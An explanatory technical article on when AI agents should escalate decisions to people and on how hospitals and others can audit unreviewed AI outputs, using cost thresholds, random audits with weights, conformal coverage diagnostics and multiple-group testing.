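Some agents decide for themselves whether to act or ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, compare this choice with a simple cost rule. Let p be the probability that the agent is right, c_w the cost of a wrong action and c_l the cost of a person's time. Acting costs (1 − p)c_w on average, and escalating costs c_l, so the agent should escalate when

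p < 1 − c_l/c_w.

If a wrong action is four times as bad as a review, the agent should escalate when it is less than 75% likely to be right. This threshold assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is wrong with probability h, escalating has an expected loss of c_l + h × c_w, where c_l is the loss from a review and c_w is the loss from a wrong action, and the threshold drops to 1 − c_l/c_w − h. With h = 10%, the threshold is 65%.

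DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on recorded human decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and films. Each model saw a case with a hint such as "91% of applications like this were approved", made a prediction, and then chose whether to act or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. It was 56% for one Qwen3.5 model and 81% for a larger one. For two other models, a straight line fitted to the results stayed above 50% even at perfect accuracy. Newer models have replaced several of these, but the spread shows that a developer can't infer a model's threshold from its size or family.

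The models also tended to overestimate their own accuracy. With the hints removed, the accuracy implied by each model's escalation rate was higher than its actual accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition.

Instructions helped some models. The table shows how often two of them made the right choice when an error carried four times the penalty of a review.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
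|---|---|---|
| No mention of costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Training Qwen3.5-9B to write out the cost calculation raised the share of right choices to almost 100%, including on film recommendations, which weren't in its training data. But the prompt gave the model the accuracy for that kind of case. Without that information, the model made up an accuracy figure, and the share of right choices fell to about 84%. The training taught it to apply the rule, but it still needed a reliable estimate of the accuracy.

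## How can missed errors be found?

A hospital with a review scheme learns the right diagnosis for the biopsies its pathologists check. For those accepted without review, it has only the model's answer, so its records contain no evidence of missed errors. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls this the selective labels problem, in which the data for judging a decision system come from the system itself.

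Medical statisticians call a version of this problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, and five have cancer. Among the biopsied patients, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9%. But if those patients are typical of others with the same scan result, about 50 people with normal scans and 67 with abnormal scans have cancer, so the scan misses 43% of cancers.

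### Recalibrating on flagged cases

Reviewers' labels are unsuitable for updating the threshold because flagged cases are a selected group, and Angelopoulos and Bates require calibration cases from the same distribution as the new ones. With many possible labels, this selection can raise or lower the threshold. With two possible labels and no empty sets, it normally lowers the threshold. Every flagged set then contains both labels, so the correct label's score is never above the current threshold, and the 90th percentile of those scores is normally below it.

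The table shows this for the useless model from earlier, which gives "cancer" a random probability between 0 and 1.

| Calibration data | Threshold | Flagged | Accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.90 | 80% | 10% |
| Flagged cases, first update | 0.82 | 64% | 18% |
| Flagged cases, second update | 0.76 | 51% | 24% |

Coverage among the flagged cases is 100% throughout, so the hospital's records would show no problem.

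### Auditing a random sample

Reviewers can find missed errors by also checking a random sample of the accepted cases, chosen with known probabilities. Each labelled case then counts as 1/p cases, where p is its probability of being labelled.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 biopsies, flags 4,000 and accepts 6,000. The hospital audits each accepted biopsy with probability 5%, which gives about 300, and finds nine wrong. Because each audited biopsy represents 20 accepted ones, the estimate is 180 missed errors, or 3% of the accepted cases and 1.8% of all cases. If reviewers also found that the model's top label was wrong for 800 of the flagged biopsies, the escape rate is 180/980, or 18%. Omitting the weights would give 9/809, or 1%.

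The estimate is rough because it is based on only nine errors. The 95% interval for the error rate among accepted cases runs from 1.4% to 5.6%, or about 80 to 340 missed errors.

The random draw is essential. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what the labels establish by themselves from what the sampling adds. Without the random draw, nine errors in 300 audited biopsies establish only that between 9 and 5,709 of the 6,000 are wrong, because the other 5,700 could all be right or all be wrong. Arifin and Yusof (2025) note in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* that corrections for missing labels usually assume the labels are "missing at random", which means that the chance of getting a label depends only on recorded information. A random draw guarantees this, unlike choosing cases because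 of complaints or doctors' hunches.

Cases can have different chances of being checked, as long as none has a zero chance. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, where its accuracy was 80.5%. They sorted answers into bands by the model's stated confidence and drew 200 for checking. The typical error of the accuracy estimate was 4.6 percentage points with equal numbers from each band, and 2.5 points with numbers proportional to the size of each band. A simple random sample of 200, which ignores confidence, would give about 2.8 points. The equal split did worse because most answers were in a few bands, and it took too many answers from the small ones.

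A second language model could judge far more answers than people can, but people still have to measure how often it is wrong. Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels this takes with the number a direct random audit needs for the same precision. On MMLU-Pro, the model judge saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of models, and on a harder test with images it saved none. These figures leave out the work of finding enough wrong answers to test the judge on. Suppose 3% of accepted answers are wrong, and a judge passes 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. It would reject more right answers than there are wrong ones, and by their formula it would take almost six times as many human labels as a direct audit.

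Auditors should also work without seeing the system's answer, since people in the trials by Cresswell and colleagues tended to follow the prediction sets they saw. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a person and an LLM independently label each sampled conversation, and a second person settles disagreements. This still misses errors when the first person and the LLM give the same wrong label.

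### Using audit labels to set the threshold

Labels requested at random can also keep the threshold up to date. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026), the system either outputs a prediction set for each case or, with a small probability ε, requests the correct label instead. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have performed on that case, including thresholds the system has never used. Dividing a threshold's total loss on the labelled cases by ε gives an unbiased estimate of its total loss over all cases. The system uses these estimates to favour thresholds that produce small sets containing the correct label.

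With T cases, M candidate thresholds and ε = 1/T^(1/3), expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3),

where the user chooses β, and a request for a label counts as a miss. The cases may change over time in any way, provided that nobody chooses them in response to the system's behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues tested this on a monitor that sorts prompts to language models into 14 safety classes. The method used labels for about 5% of prompts, and its prediction sets were only somewhat larger than those of a method that used every label. However, the formal bound is weak for a stream this short, falling 23 points below β with 8,584 prompts and 32 thresholds. Reducing that gap to 5 points would take about 840,000 cases, though only about 9,000 of them would need labels. The guarantee is also an average over the whole stream, so the accepted cases still need their own audit.

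### How many cases to audit

If an audit of n cases finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Drug-safety researchers call this the rule of three, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. For 300 cases the limit is 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would make no errors in 300 random cases only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). Finding one error raises the limit to 1.6%, and finding three raises it to 2.6%.

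A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 cases is only 22%. A hospital that wants to show a rate below 1% should therefore plan to review more than 300 cases. If it finds three errors, it would need about 770 cases to show that the rate is below 1%.

Making the same statement about a group that makes up 5% of accepted cases requires 300 cases from that group. A simple random sample would need about 6,000 cases to include that many. Drawing 300 directly from the group requires far less review, but those cases then need their own weights in any overall estimate.

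Finding no errors is reassuring only if the auditors would have recognised them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes this point about drug trials. When a trial reports no harm, the first question is how thoroughly anyone looked for it.

Estimates of the escape rate are particularly unstable because they depend on a handful of missed cases. In the scan example, finding two cancers among the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans would put the escape rate at 23%, and finding none would put it at zero. Cronin and Vickers also reanalysed a published study of a virus test for cervical cancer, in which 122 of 435 participants had the definitive examination. The study's corrected estimate was that the test caught 100% of cases, but one missed case would have cut that to 70%.

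### Looking for groups nobody has named

A group audit requires someone to name the group. To find groups nobody has named, researchers take a random sample of all cases, get the correct label for each, record whether the prediction set contains it, and look for regions where coverage is low.

The coverage gap is the average distance between each group's coverage and the target, with groups often formed by clustering similar cases. Large groups can hide a problem by mixing well-covered and badly covered cases, while small groups make each estimate noisy, as with the 114 skin conditions earlier. *Colorful Pinball* (2025) describes this trade-off.

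*Knowing what you know* (Cauchois, Gupta and Duchi, 2020) proposes worst-slab coverage, a method that searches for the region where coverage is lowest. A slab is the set of cases for which a weighted sum of the measurements lies between two limits. The method tries 1,000 random sets of weights and reports the lowest coverage it finds in any slab that contains at least a given share of the cases.

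The lowest of many noisy coverage estimates is usually too low, especially when samples are small, as with the worst of the 1,000 sketch classes. Romano, Sesia and Candès (2020), in *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage*, therefore use 25% of the test data to find the slab with the lowest coverage and the other 75% to measure its coverage. *TabReliBench* (2026) uses half of the data for each step and considers one measurement at a time.

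### Training a classifier to find the misses

*Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, from December 2025, tests for uneven coverage by training a classifier to predict whether a case's set contains the right answer. If coverage is 90% for every input, nothing about a case helps with this prediction, and the best forecast is always 90%. If the classifier does better than this constant forecast on new cases, coverage is uneven. The paper calls the improvement the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT) and computes it as follows.

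1. Divide the labelled cases into, say, five parts.
2. For each part, train a classifier on the other four to predict whether a case's set contains the right answer.
3. On the part left out, subtract the classifier's loss from the loss of the constant forecast 1 − α.
4. Average the differences over all cases.

In the version that the paper recommends, the amount a case adds depends only on whether the classifier places it above or below the target and whether its set contains the right answer. At a 90% target, a case placed below 90% adds 0.9 if its set misses the right answer and −0.1 if it doesn't. A case placed above 90% adds −0.9 if its set misses and 0.1 if it doesn't.

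Suppose the classifier places 200 of 1,000 biopsies below the 90% coverage target, and 60 of their prediction sets miss the true diagnosis. Of the other 800 sets, 40 miss it. The first group adds 60 × 0.9 − 140 × 0.1 = 40, and the second adds 760 × 0.1 − 40 × 0.9 = 40, so the ERT is 80/1,000, or 8 points. This is the average distance from 90%, since coverage is 20 points below the target in the first group and 5 points above it in the second. Under-coverage accounts for half of the ERT.

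The paper compared diagnostics in a simulation with 1,500 test cases and eight measurements, only one of which affected difficulty. One kind of prediction set had exactly 90% coverage for every input, while the other had uneven coverage that differed from the 90% target by an average of 9.8 percentage points.

| Diagnostic | Uneven coverage | Even coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage gap over clusters | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
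| Coverage in the worst cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| ERT | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |

The clusters barely distinguished the two, and worst-slab coverage suggested a serious failure in both. Size-stratified coverage couldn't help either, because the uneven sets were all the same size. On eight real datasets, LightGBM, a fast decision-tree method, recovered about twice as much unevenness as clustering.

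An imperfect classifier underestimates ERT on average, so an ERT near zero doesn't establish that coverage is even. *Co-optimization for Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2026) uses a simple linear classifier, so it treats its ERT as a check for linear patterns only. No classifier can find a problem that depends on something missing from the data.

In *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also train a classifier on the misses, but they use its estimate of each case's coverage directly. They use these estimates to calculate roughly what share of cases are under-covered, and a scheme could send new cases with low estimated coverage to a person. In simulations with 2,000 cases, the method ranked nine ways of making intervals in roughly the right order (rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.80 with the true order). However, this method counts noise in the estimates as uneven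 coverage, whereas ERT counts only predictions that succeed on unseen cases.

Noise is a bigger problem for the diagnostic in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, which uses each case's nearest neighbours to estimate how much coverage varies between inputs. With 1,000 cases, it uses six neighbours. Even if coverage were 95% everywhere, estimates from six cases would have a variance of about 0.008. The paper's measured variances are between 0.007 and 0.015, so chance may account for much of this variation.

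All these tools can look for missed errors directly if each accepted answer is labeled right or wrong, but the data may contain too few errors. A classifier can learn almost nothing from nine errors in 300 cases. At the same error rate, 5,000 audited cases would contain about 150 errors.

### Checking many groups at once

If a hospital runs independent tests on 20 groups that have no problem, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Claiming that all 20 groups are safe also requires a correction for the number of groups. To be 95% confident that every group's error rate is below 1%, a hospital using the simplest correction needs about 600 cases without an error in each group, twice as many as if it were testing only one group.

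*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers a less wasteful method for overlapping groups. It resamples the audit data many times to estimate how far off the estimates for all groups tend to be together. In an example with 4,000 cases and one measurement ranging from 0 to 5, Cherian and Candès bounded coverage in 1,275 intervals at once. With 95% confidence, no interval of length 1 had coverage below 80.2%.

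Their second method lists groups that seem to have a problem and limits the expected share of false entries, for instance to 10%. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) has the same aim. This weaker standard suits a search, since a false entry only leads to some extra checking. Declaring a group safe requires the stricter method, because a mistake there leaves the group's errors unreviewed.

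The hospital doesn't need the correction if it uses separate data to choose and test a single group. It can search half of its audit sample in any way it likes, choose one group, and measure that group's coverage in the other half. Naming the groups before looking at their coverage, as in the Alzheimer's audit, also keeps the choice from biasing the result, but testing several named groups still requires the correction.

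### What a scheme should report

An evaluation of an escalation scheme should include the scheme's acceptance rate, its error among accepted cases and its coverage, for each group and with intervals. The table gives these figures for the 10,000 biopsies above, after a second audit that drew 300 accepted biopsies from each of three groups. The intervals reflect only the audit's sampling error.

| Group | Cases | Accepted | Wrong in audit | Error among accepted (95% interval) | Coverage (95% interval) |
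|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine screening | 7,000 | 64% | 3 of 300 | 1% (0.2–2.9%) | 97% (96–98%) |
| Previously treated | 2,000 | 40% | 12 of 300 | 4% (2.1–6.9%) | 90% (89–91%) |
| New laboratory | 1,000 | 70% | 45 of 300 | 15% (11–20%) | 88% (84–90%) |
| All, weighted | 10,000 | 60% | | 3% (2–4%) | 95% (94–96%) |

Pooling the audits without weights would give an overall error of 60/900, or 6.7%. That figure overrepresents the new laboratory, which supplies a third of the audited biopsies but only 12% of the accepted ones.

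Coverage for the new laboratory is close to the 90% target, and its interval just reaches 90%. This group could pass a check based on coverage alone, even though about one in seven of its unreviewed diagnoses is wrong. Previously treated patients have similar coverage but a much lower error rate among unreviewed diagnoses, because a pathologist reviews most of the sets that miss the correct diagnosis.
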